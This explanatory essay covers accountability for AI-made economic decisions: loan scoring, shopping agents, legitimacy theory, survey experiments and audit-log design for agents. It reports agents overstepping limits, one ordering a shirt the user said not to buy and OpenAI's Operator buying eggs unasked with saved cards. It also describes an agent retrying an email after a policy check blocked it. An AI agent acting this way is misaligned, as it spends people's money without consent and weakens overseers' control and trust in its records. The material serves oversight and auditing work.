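# Accountability for economic decisions made by AI: audit logs, traceability and the right to challenge

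## What it means to answer for an automated economic decision

Firms and public bodies leave many economic decisions to software. Banks score loan applicants with statistical models, and retailers let programs change prices. Some shoppers use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a payment service, with little or no human approval of each step. Research on accountability for such decisions began in public administration and law and now includes computer science. Researchers study who has to explain a machine's decision, to whom, and what follows if the explanation is bad. The duty to explain usually falls on the deployer, the firm or public body that uses an AI system to decide or act. The decision subject is the person or firm that the decision is about.

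Suppose a woman with a steady income applies to her bank for a loan that she would repay. The bank's model gives her a low score, the bank's software turns the score into a refusal, and the bank sends her a letter the same afternoon. No employee has read her application. The cause may be a wrong figure in her file or a flaw in the model, and she has no way to tell which.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a second case, in which a user asks a shopping agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. Something similar happened in 2025 to Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who had asked OpenAI's agent Operator to look for eggs. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a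 mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, according to his column as reprinted in the NZ Herald.

### From scoring to bargaining

The loan refusal is the oldest kind of automated economic action, in which a program produces a number and a rule turns it into a yes or a no. Automated pricing goes further because the program's output affects every customer at once. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* reports that Walmart secured two US patents in 2026, one of them for a system that would automatically mark down prices based on predicted demand and shoppers' sensitivity to price. Other tools spend money when a condition the user set in advance is met. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes a test of an Amazon tool that watches a product and buys it once the price has dropped far enough.

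Agents that choose, pay and negotiate do more than automate tasks. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) distinguish automation, where software takes over or assists with a task, from agentic action, where the system helps select, order, carry out and check economic acts. They also suggest that fast action that nobody can audit or override may leave an economy fragile.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI agents traded on people's behalf. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees, and its model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent with a $100 budget then traded for each person. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange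 the goods. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, it randomly assigned each participant's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus sold it, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. They were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues for small sums, so the gap may be a different size in commercial markets. The people who did worse did not notice, which is a problem for accountability because people don't ask for an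 explanation of a loss they cannot see.

Such trade still appears limited. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports that the retail technology researcher Matt Maher said at a conference panel in June 2026 that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, partly because retailers had tried to block outside agents. Automated refusals have a much longer history, and most thinking about accountability developed around decisions of that kind.

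### Actor and forum

The definition of accountability used most in this research comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word has its roots in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to give a count of what they possessed. The duty has since reversed, and authorities now owe the account to citizens.

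Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the relationship also fits a private bank if something obliges the bank to answer. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies it to algorithmic systems in general and treats records as the material an actor uses to give its account.

In the loan case the actor is the bank, even though the model produced the score. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a similar definition to AI systems themselves and finds that in too many cases people cannot question them, let alone sanction them. A current language model can at least produce an answer when someone asks why it acted, but a fine or damages must fall on someone with money and legal standing, which here means the bank.

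The forum is whoever can call the bank to account, such as a court, a financial supervisor or an ombudsman. The applicant does not automatically qualify. She can question the bank, but it decides what to tell her unless law or contract obliges it to reply. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes people in her position as "accountability-seeking". They claim the standing to demand an answer, and the organisation may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse.

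In this account, explanation includes justification. A letter stating that the applicant's score fell below the cutoff informs her but does not justify the refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to show why such a score is a good reason to turn her down, and then take questions, such as which income figure the model used and where the bank got it. Publishing a description of the model would not be enough because, as Bovens points out, transparency does not necessarily bring scrutiny by a specific forum.

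Judging a decision requires a standard, which *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, lists as a separate element. A court would judge the refusal against lending law, while an ombudsman might ask more broadly whether the bank had treated the applicant fairly. The consequences could be a fine, an order to reconsider or bad publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to impose sanctions but can still be very effective at securing redress. But if the bank cannot face any consequences, it is not accountable to the forum, even if it explains its decision.

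### The engineer's narrower sense

Computer scientists often use "accountability" in a narrower sense. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent system as accountable when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. The paper concentrates on policies that a machine can check, such as a rule that a given tool requires the user's prior approval.

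This check works well for the shirt. The user's rule was not to buy and the log shows an order, so the auditor can record a violation and look for the component that caused it. The check is much less useful for the loan. If the bank's policy is to refuse everyone below the cutoff and the applicant's score was below it, the auditor will find that the refusal complied with the policy. The check doesn't cover whether the cutoff was defensible or whether the bank has a duty to answer her.

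Even a shopping agent can follow all of its user's instructions and still leave the user dissatisfied. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, describes a hypothetical agent that books a flight meeting all of the traveller's specifications, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller has to clear customs and recheck bags. The agent broke no rule because nobody had thought to write one against such a short connection.

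*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) singles out early work by Weitzner and colleagues, who suggested that instead of relying only on locking data away, designers should make leaks easy to trace and let the existing legal system punish misbehaviour. The technical work was meant to supply evidence to a forum such as a court, rather than to replace it.

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they set five conditions for auditability. Their claim follows almost directly from their definition of accountability, because their auditor works from the record alone. The claim is too strong under Bovens's definition, because a court can hold a bank liable for a refusal that the bank cannot reconstruct, and may judge the bank more harshly for being unable to do so. However, both the court and the bank will have trouble finding out what went wrong.

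### Properties that come apart

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what it did. This evidence usually comes from an audit log, a time-ordered record of the system's actions that someone else can check later. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through data, model versions, agents and firms to whoever authorised it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a design principle from the US standards institute NIST that it should be possible to trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf the system takes it. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also calls for records of how people built the system and for what purpose.

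Luitel's shirt example shows how a purchase can leave plenty of evidence and still be hard to trace. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task the user set.

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision made about them, have it reviewed, and have it reversed if it is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving someone enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke its decision. The wider sense is more useful here because a person needs someone to hear their demand as well as grounds for making it.

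*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) illustrates the difference between contestability and recourse with a refused loan. An applicant who contests the refusal argues that she would have repaid the loan and that the bank should reverse its decision. Recourse means assuming the refusal was correct and advising her what to change, such as paying off other debts, to get a different answer next time.

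A decision can be traceable without being contestable. A bank may know exactly which model version scored an applicant, on what data, and which manager approved its use, yet give her nobody to complain to. Contract terms can create a milder version of this problem. Under Target's March 2026 terms, purchases by an AI agent that the customer has authorised count as "transactions authorized by you", Thubron reports. This makes the customer the responsible party and weakens the complaint that they never approved the order, although Target says its ordinary returns policy still applies.

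A decision can also be contestable without being auditable. If a bank's system refuses a loan and leaves no usable log, a loan officer can still decide the application afresh from the applicant's papers. The applicant may then get her loan, but whatever fault caused the refusal remains in place for the next person.

Legitimacy is harder to define because the word has two senses. In the normative sense, power over someone is legitimate if it is rightful, and in the sociological sense, it is legitimate if the people affected believe it is rightful. If the bank refuses people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, it could log every refusal, trace each one to the executive who set the rule, and offer every applicant a hearing that corrects any mistake in applying it. An applicant might still say, with some reason, that the bank has no right to judge her by her neighbours. Huang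 and Grote treat such objections as a matter of justification, which concerns the use of a model on everyone it may affect, and distinguish them from challenges to a single decision. The sociological sense can also mislead, because people may accept an arrangement that isn't rightful. In Anthropic's market, the people with weaker agents thought their deals were fair, but that was not evidence that the arrangement had treated them well.

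### Why automation strains older arrangements

Long before computers, public agencies controlled their officials through measures such as a superior's signature, legal review before a decision took effect, and appeal to a court afterwards. Signatures and legal review take time. PayPal expects that AI may cut purchase decisions from hours or days to seconds, and at that speed a human check either delays the purchase or comes after it. The Washington Post's columnist, for example, learned about the egg purchase from a credit card alert, minutes after walking away from the computer.

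*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands changed its handling of speeding offences in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency's computers generated the fines. An official looked at a case only if the driver appealed, and few drivers did. An agency that works this way learns of its errors mainly from people with the time and confidence to object.

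Responsibility also spreads across more parties. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty outsiders have in working out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their part. These strategies all presuppose a single organisation. They work for the loan, where a court can hold the bank to account. The shirt purchase involves a retailer, an agent provider and a payment service with no common head, and each can verify only its own part. Meanwhile, the user has a charge to pay. KSL reports that several large banks have warned that the cost may stay with the consumer when an agent they authorised to buy misunderstands them.

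Even before modern AI, some decisions were made without any official who could remember making them. Bovens and Zouridis describe a Dutch student grants office whose officials once knew most applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. By the early 1980s, the officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. But the officials' earlier judgments could be unfair. The office might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly once expert systems fully supported the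 decision-making.

Still, a student could have asked the old official for a reason. In the automated office, the discretion had passed to the designers who turned the statute into code, and they never dealt with the student. An administrative court rejected their reading of the law on one point, the treatment of travel expenses. The designers had at least written a definite rule, which a judge could compare with the statute. A model that derives its scores from past loans may contain no rule that anyone could state as plainly, and the employee who handles a loan applicant's complaint may be unable to explain the decision to her.

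## Why legitimacy may depend on records and a right to challenge

Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have all given reasons to think that a bank that refuses someone a loan owes her, or the public, more than a correct decision. If she would in fact have defaulted, though, it is not obvious what she loses when nobody at the bank can explain the refusal. These writers disagree about what legitimacy is, so they also disagree about how far it depends on records and hearings.

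### What the powerful owe to the people under them

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) says that A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options or attitudes and B cannot do the same to A. The bank can decide whether the applicant buys a house, and she has no comparable control over the bank. Software also concentrates power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret program that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the US. The chief executive of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

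Lazar next argues that such power needs a justification even when it does good, because it exposes B to wrongful interference, places A above B, and leaves a community with less control over its shared life. A good purpose settles what the power is for, but not how the holder uses it (which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy) or who gave the holder the right to it (proper authority). Procedural legitimacy requires known rules, applied consistently. People facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and defend themselves, and either individuals or the public's representatives must be able to hold the powerful to these standards.

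Lazar argues that high-stakes power is legitimate only if the people under it can find out whether it is legitimate. Suppose a town wants 100 residents to serve as litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record of its choice. The next day, a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The computer may have chosen this constable, but the constable cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. In this example, the constables need a record to have authority at all, as well as to prove it later.

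Those who govern through computational systems must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the power is rightful. They must also be able to trace each decision to the person who made it, to whoever authorised that person, and so on back to the public. Lazar wants to know which rules the system applied, what data the model learned from, whether similar people got similar treatment, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and whose choices contributed to it. Those in power do not have to give a technical account of the model's internals.

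For Lazar, the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, but also to the people subject to a decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) therefore goes too far when it summarises the duty as having nothing to do with individuals understanding their own outcomes. Still, a bank could meet much of the duty by opening its scoring system to public representatives. Lazar prefers this approach where people could game a system if they knew how it worked.

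The duty also applies only to power used to govern, meaning to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. A shopping agent that orders an unwanted shirt is not governing anyone. A system that decides who gets credit comes closer to governing. But Lazar's main cases are public agencies and digital platforms, and a small bank with many competitors could reasonably say that it makes offers and does not govern.

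### What automation removes from due process

Lazar's argument covers new forms of power in general. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron made a narrower argument about US government agencies. In the twentieth century, Congress and the courts let agencies grow on condition that they followed certain procedures. Agencies had to give people notice and a hearing before taking away their benefits, and usually had to let the public comment on a general rule before adopting it.

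According to Citron, automated systems decide individual cases and make rules without the safeguards that apply to either task. They make rules because programmers change the substance of a policy when they turn it into code. If an agency's notice gives no reasons and the public never saw the coded rule, the agency is exercising its power without meeting the conditions attached to it.

Citron illustrates this with Colorado's public benefits system, whose programmers had altered more than nine hundred rules. A 60-year-old food stamp recipient loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Under federal law she is homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps. The caseworker answers the software's questions about her living situation and whether she is a "beggar", and the software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misdescribed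 the stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives. The "beggar" question, which no federal or state policy called for, may also have affected the result. She cannot find out what went wrong because the system kept no audit log of the facts and rules behind its decisions. She also cannot tell whether the safeguard she missed was a hearing, which could correct a factual mistake, or public comment on an invented rule.

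A hearing may not help her much either, because Citron expects hearing officers to show automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer's answer even against contrary evidence. An expert witness could examine the software for faults, but US courts decide whether to require extra procedure with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including cost. If an expert costs $30,000 and the recipient has wrongly lost $2,000, a court would refuse. But if the same fault would later cost 500 other people $2,000 each, correcting the code once saves them $1 million at almost no further expense. Citron argues that courts should count those future cases. In older disputes, by contrast, the cost of a procedure recurred every time. When the Supreme Court denied full hearings to suspended school pupils in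 *Goss v. Lopez*, it reasoned that schools would have to pay for one at every later suspension.

Citron would require agencies to build audit logs into their systems, partly because a detailed log might make hearing officers less likely to assume the computer is right. Officers would also have to explain in writing how much they relied on the computer.

Calo and Citron (2021) connect the problem to legitimacy in *The Automated Administrative State*, arguing that agencies hold delegated power because people trust their expertise. Officials are hardly exercising that expertise when they cannot explain why their own software ended someone's benefits.

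Constitutional due process restrains governments, so it doesn't apply when a private bank refuses a loan. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue that its principles should still shape the rules for credit scoring. They want regulators to be able to test scoring systems, and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge adverse decisions. Their argument is by analogy, so it works only to the extent that a lender's power resembles a government agency's.

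### Why people accept decisions that go against them

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept the decisions of courts, police and other authorities. According to Waldman and Martin's summary of this work in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, even people who came out worse were willing to comply if the process had been fair. A process was fair if people had a say and the authority was neutral, treated them with respect and explained itself in terms they could follow. Researchers studying courts have since disputed how much process matters, because people who disagree with a ruling also tend to think less of the court that made it.

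Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, builds on Tyler and uses legitimacy in its sociological sense, meaning people's belief that a power is rightful. Abiri's first premise is that good performance does not create this belief. Social media let far more people publish, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. The second premise is that people form the belief based on who wrote the rules, whether the reasons make sense to them, and whether they can have a decision reconsidered. Abiri concludes that law can't command the belief but can create conditions in which people are likely to form it, and offers three principles for doing so.

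The first is integration, which means making the rules in institutions whose authority a society already accepts. For the bank, a regulator might supervise an industry code on credit scoring instead of leaving each lender to write its own. Familiarity means presenting the rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use. The bank would publish a plain rulebook stating which factors count, keep its terms stable, and announce changes with a dated explanation. Contestation means a credible second look. An applicant can easily file a challenge, an impartial reviewer with access to the relevant information reconsiders the decision, and a successful challenge can correct the rule as well as the result.

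### If the decisions are good

Many people would choose a medical treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. The same reasoning applies to credit. If a model turns away fewer people who would have repaid and lends to fewer who would default, then reasons and hearings are a formality that borrowers pay for. Hearings can even make results worse if articulate applicants persuade lenders to give them loans and others do not.

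Lazar replies that a wise and kind dictator is still a dictator, and people have reason to overthrow one. This will not persuade someone who cares only about results, but Lazar's other reply is stronger. People can tolerate a mysterious treatment because it has been tested in clinical trials, they have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Pre-trial detention lacks these features. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can learn what that defendant would have done if released.

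Lending falls in between. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a random sample of applicants below the cutoff, so its accuracy is easier to test than a detention program's. But the bank's interests differ from the applicant's, since refusing one good borrower reduces its profit only slightly, while she may lose a house. Even someone who cares only about results therefore needs evidence from outside the bank that the results are good. This is a reason to keep records that outsiders can test. It is a weaker reason to hold individual hearings, which on this view help only if they catch errors that testing misses.

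### If the customer can leave

One objection is that a state needs legitimacy because people cannot easily escape its decisions, whereas a firm only makes offers. A shopkeeper needs no public authority to decide what to sell or at what price. A refused borrower can go to another lender, and a bank that keeps turning away good customers will lose business to one that doesn't. If the law made every lender keep detailed records and hear every complaint, credit would cost more, and small lenders might struggle to compete. Lazar accepts part of this objection, since the requirements of legitimacy can be very permissive when the stakes are low. The objection works well for the shirt, which the buyer can return before choosing a different agent.

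Going to another lender helps little when lenders share a score. Suppose an applicant approaches five banks that all buy their scores from one company, and that company has wrongly recorded a default against her. All five scores will reflect the same error. None of the banks can see that she is a good customer, so none has a reason to compete for her. She can't take her business away from the scoring company either, because she was never its customer. Pasquale notes in *The Credit Scoring Conundrum* that a bad score may cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars while the formula remains a trade secret.

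Credit is also hard to do without. In *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data*, Hurley and Adebayo point out that Americans need good credit to buy a home or car or start a business, and that many also need it to get a job, rent a home or get insurance. They find that individuals have little control over their scores and even less ability to contest mistakes. Two of Lazar's arguments about digital platforms also apply to credit. One is that consent justifies a firm's power only if people had a reasonable alternative. The other is that a customer who shares data may enable inferences about others who never agreed.

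People also have to know that something is wrong before they will leave. Those with weaker agents in Anthropic's trial market saw no reason to switch because they had not noticed their losses. The exit argument holds when alternatives are cheap and independent of each other and customers can see how they are doing. A shared credit score meets none of these conditions, so the company behind it seems much more like a public agency than a shop.

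### What the experiments found

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, measured how people judge automated decisions by firms. They ran nine surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 384 to 538 respondents in each. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions, such as whom to hire or which insurance claims to pay, and rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate on a scale from −100 to +100. Depending on the survey, the descriptions also differed in the outcome, the safeguards and an additional fact, for example that the program had partly relied on race or the day of the week.

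| What respondents read about the decision | No safeguard mentioned | Appeal to a review board |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome for the person | 33.23 | 35.83 |
| Bad outcome for the person | −4.07 | 17.89 |
| Partly based on the day of the week | −21.87 | −13.12 |
| Partly based on race | −34.09 | −31.94 |

Bad outcomes were rated about 22 points higher on average when people could appeal, and the gap between bad and good outcomes was roughly halved. These figures overstate the effect specific to appeals, because they compare a survey that mentioned no safeguards with one in which every decision had some. Within the second survey, an appeal scored 8.33 points higher than simply telling the person that a computer had decided. An annual external audit scored 2.96 points higher than that notice, and an impact assessment 4.61 points lower. Oversight of the program by a professional made no significant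 difference. In another survey, which left out the outcomes, the audit, the assessment and the human overseer all scored below the notice.

An appeal made no significant difference to how respondents rated decisions based partly on race. When the descriptions also gave the outcome, an appeal added about ten points, but the rating was still −24.59 even when the outcome was good. Respondents evidently cared about the grounds for a decision as well as the procedure. But they were judging brief stories about other people, and someone who has just been denied a loan may react differently.

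Evidence is mixed on whether human oversight makes automated decisions more acceptable. Waldman and Martin used a similar design to study public decisions, including parole, policing and which health services patients receive. Keeping a person involved made these automated decisions seem more legitimate, even when significant errors were likely. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis, reports an experiment with 164 people on automated decisions in Dutch local government. Participants saw the decisions as less legitimate when no human oversaw them and when the task was complex. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which contestability made procedures seem fairer and human oversight had no detectable effect. The results may differ because people expect a human in government more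 than in business, but the studies also measured different things, which could explain the disagreement instead.

Explanations are harder to assess because most studies have tested them on their own. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers should study their effect alongside people's right to contest decisions. On this view, an explanation should also cover the reasons for developing and deploying the system. An applicant who learns only which of her figures lowered her score cannot use that to question the bank's decision to score people this way.

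### An appeal that changes nothing

Martin and Waldman's respondents learned that the person could appeal to a review board, but not whether the board had ever reversed a decision. Their higher ratings therefore measure the effect of offering an appeal, and a firm could get that effect without ever correcting a decision.

A bank could have a courteous employee listen to each applicant who appeals, look up the same score, and send a clear letter confirming the refusal. Tyler's findings suggest that many applicants would accept the result because they had a voice and were treated with respect. But the appeals would not make the bank's power more rightful in the normative sense, because nothing an applicant said could have affected the decision.

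Abiri calls such procedures "legitimacy-washing" and cites survey research from China in which respondents saw policies as more legitimate when the authorities followed legal forms. This held even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, and even when the policy was online censorship, though fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri expects such procedures to backfire once people see that they are only for show. That may take a long time in lending, where each applicant sees only her own letter. Someone would have to collect the results of all 1,000 appeals to notice that none had succeeded. Even then, the bank could say that its first decisions had been right, and an outsider would need its records to re-examine a sample of them.

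An appeals process can correct mistakes without settling whether a company should have the power to make the decisions in the first place. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, gives reasons for its rulings. Abiri credits experiments of this kind with reducing arbitrariness, but argues that they cannot justify a company holding so much power over public speech. Similarly, even an effective review board cannot justify a bank's power to judge applicants by their neighbourhood.

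The two senses of legitimacy can also differ in the opposite way. An external audit can help show whether a firm's power is rightful, but Martin and Waldman's respondents gave firms little or no credit for having one.

### How much each argument requires

On Lazar's argument, records and a means of challenge are both necessary when someone governs others and the stakes are high. Without records, nobody can tell whether the deployer followed its rules or had the right to make them, and rules that nobody can enforce do not limit its power. Records and a means of challenge are not sufficient, because a deployer could log every decision and hear every complaint while pursuing a bad end or exercising power that nobody gave it. Lazar requires that explanations be possible on demand, so the argument is a stronger case for keeping good evidence about a system than for explaining every decision to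 every applicant.

Under Citron's argument, a US agency must provide notice and a hearing when it takes away a legally protected benefit. In practice, the agency also needs audit logs, because it cannot give reasons that its system never recorded. These safeguards are not enough if the hearing officer reads the log and still defers to the computer. For private firms, the argument strongly supports safeguards on a shared credit score but gives much weaker support to safeguards on an ordinary purchase.

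Abiri treats a credible second look as essential to legitimacy, but the experiments support only the claim that it helps. Respondents rated good outcomes as legitimate even without an appeal, and offering an appeal did not make decisions based on race seem legitimate to them. Records help even less directly, by letting a reviewer find mistakes and give reasons that people will believe. A firm that wanted only acceptance would therefore have little reason to keep the logs that an appeal needs to work, even though it would have good reason to advertise one.

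## What an audit log has to record

An appeal or outside audit can examine only the facts that somebody recorded. Many facts about a decision soon disappear if nobody records them, because shops change their prices, firms update their models, and a language model may answer the same request differently the next time. A deployer therefore has to choose what its log will hold before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

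### One purchase, entry by entry

Suppose a user types, "Buy me a white cotton shirt in medium for less than $30 including delivery, and check with me before you pay." The agent compares several shops and proposes a $26 shirt with $3 delivery, which the user approves. The agent sends the payment, gets no reply within ten seconds and sends it again. Both payments go through, and the user's bank statement shows two charges of $29.

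An auditor needs a log entry for each step the agent took to work out what happened. Some steps are tool calls, in which the agent sends a request to another program, such as a shop's ordering system. The details the agent supplies, such as size and quantity, are the call's arguments.

| Step | What the entry should contain | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's exact words, the time and the account | Whether the user asked for a purchase, and within what limits |
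| Model and policy version | The model, the agent software and the rules in force, such as the $30 limit | Whether a recent update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Data read | The product pages as the agent received them | Whether the shop misstated the price or the agent misread it |
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, such as item, size and address | Whether the agent ordered the shirt it had proposed |
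| Approval | What the agent showed the user, the user's answer and the time | Whether the user agreed to this shirt at this price |
| Payment | The payee, amount and card, with a reference to the approval | Whether the payment matched what the user approved |
| Retry | A reference to the first attempt and the reason for repeating it | Whether the second payment belonged to the same order |
| Outcome | The replies of the shop and the payment service to each attempt | Whether both payments went through |

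With all eight entries, the auditor can see that the user approved one order for $29 and that the agent paid for it twice after a timeout. The agent should have checked with the payment service whether the first payment had succeeded before sending another. The auditor needs the retry entry to tell the repeated payment from a second order, and the approval entry to tell whether the user agreed to pay at all.

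An audit log has to record the content of the pages that the agent read, not only their web addresses. If a shop raises a price to $34, above the user's limit, after the agent has bought the item, an auditor who opens the page a week later may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the limit.

Many existing logs record much less than this. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that traditional logs of financial operations typically capture only events such as "payment executed", with no clear link to what the user wanted or approved. Such entries would add no information beyond what is already on the bank statement.

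### Working back from the verdict

Nian and colleagues derive their five conditions for auditability from the verdict that an auditor has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy. r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the log against alteration. In the shirt case, the auditor might find that the agent paid the shop $29 (s) while retrying after a timeout (c), that this broke a rule that each approval covers one payment (ν), that the agent's payment software was responsible (r), and that the log carried digital signatures (σ).

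Each part of the verdict needs its own kind of evidence, so each has a matching condition and its own measures.

| Condition | Part of the verdict | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | Coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log; fidelity, the average share of necessary fields that survive for each logged action |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | The share of phases that appear in the log; the amount of activity in the missing phases |
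| Policy checkability | ν | Decidability, the share of policies that the log can settle; the delay before a violation becomes detectable |
| Responsibility attribution | r | The share of relevant actions that the log links all the way back to whoever started the task; the average length of the chain it recovers |
| Evidence integrity | σ | A four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures; the time needed to verify the log |

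Low coverage and low fidelity are different failures. If an agent queries a database and the log records only that it did so, the action counts as covered, but nobody can reconstruct what the agent asked for or received. A log of such entries can have a coverage of 1 and a fidelity close to 0.

Nian and colleagues illustrate lifecycle coverage with an office agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The auditor can see both actions, but the log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without this information, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the check.

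A phase is a run of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as a retry or an approval. A log that covers nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also count how much activity the missing phases contained. If a log has no approval phase, telling whether the agent skipped the approval or the logging failed remains an open problem. They suggest that this may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

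The paper argues that all five conditions are necessary, because a verdict with any part left empty is incomplete and a verdict based on a log that can be altered is untrustworthy. It considers other conditions, but treats speed as part of policy checkability and privacy as a constraint on how to collect evidence. It has no formal proof that the list is complete.

Under the paper's formal definition, a run of an agent is auditable if it meets thresholds on seven of the ten measures. Each deployment sets its own thresholds, and the paper gives no guidance on what counts as good enough. Each deployment also has its own list of relevant actions. A firm that leaves page views off that list could report full coverage and still be unable to tell whether the shop or the agent got the price wrong.

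### When more logging does not help

For any policy that a machine can check, a log can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the policy, or lack the information needed to decide. That information is often missing because of the log's schema, which is the list of fields that its entries can contain.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and let S be the steps whose entries could supply them. If any field in F is absent from the entries for every step in S, the policy is undecidable. This is because an auditor needs every field in F to decide the policy, and combining entries cannot supply a field that none of them contains. The authors admit that this is "not a deep result", but it means that if a schema has no field for approvals, no number of entries will show whether the user approved a payment.

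In a hypothetical example, a shopping agent takes 10 relevant actions in each purchase. Nine leave a log entry, but a query about delivery times does not, so coverage is 9/10, or 0.9.

Each entry should have six fields: the time, the tool, its arguments, the reply, the model version and the approval. The approval is always missing because the schema has no field for it. Across many purchases, the reply is missing from half of the entries. An entry therefore records 4.5 of the six fields on average, so fidelity is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

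The deployer has five policies. The agent may spend no more than $30, may buy only from shops on a list, and may pay only while running a model version that the deployer has tested. An auditor can check these three from the arguments and the model version. The other two require the user to approve every payment, and to approve it again if the price then rises. An auditor can't check either of these without the missing approval field, so decidability is 3/5.

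If the developer responds by logging the delivery query and every page the agent scrolls through, coverage rises to 1 and the log may grow to ten times its size, but decidability stays at 0.6 because none of the new entries records an approval. Adding the one missing field would raise decidability to 1 for future purchases. Past purchases would remain undecidable unless the approvals left a trace elsewhere, such as in messages on the user's phone.

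The proposition assumes that an auditor needs all of a policy's fields to establish either compliance or a violation, which is not true of every rule. If a payment must be under $30 and have the user's approval, a logged payment of $45 breaks the rule whether or not the user approved it. A schema with the right field also doesn't guarantee an answer, because the field may be blank for the payment in dispute.

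Decidability can also be overstated. If the unlogged tenth action had been a payment, an auditor might wrongly conclude from the log that the agent had kept to its $30 limit. A deployer could also raise the score from 3/5 to 8/10 by adding five trivial rules that its log can settle, but the user would still be unable to show that a payment lacked approval. An auditor should therefore check which policies are undecidable as well as how many.

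### The life of a model

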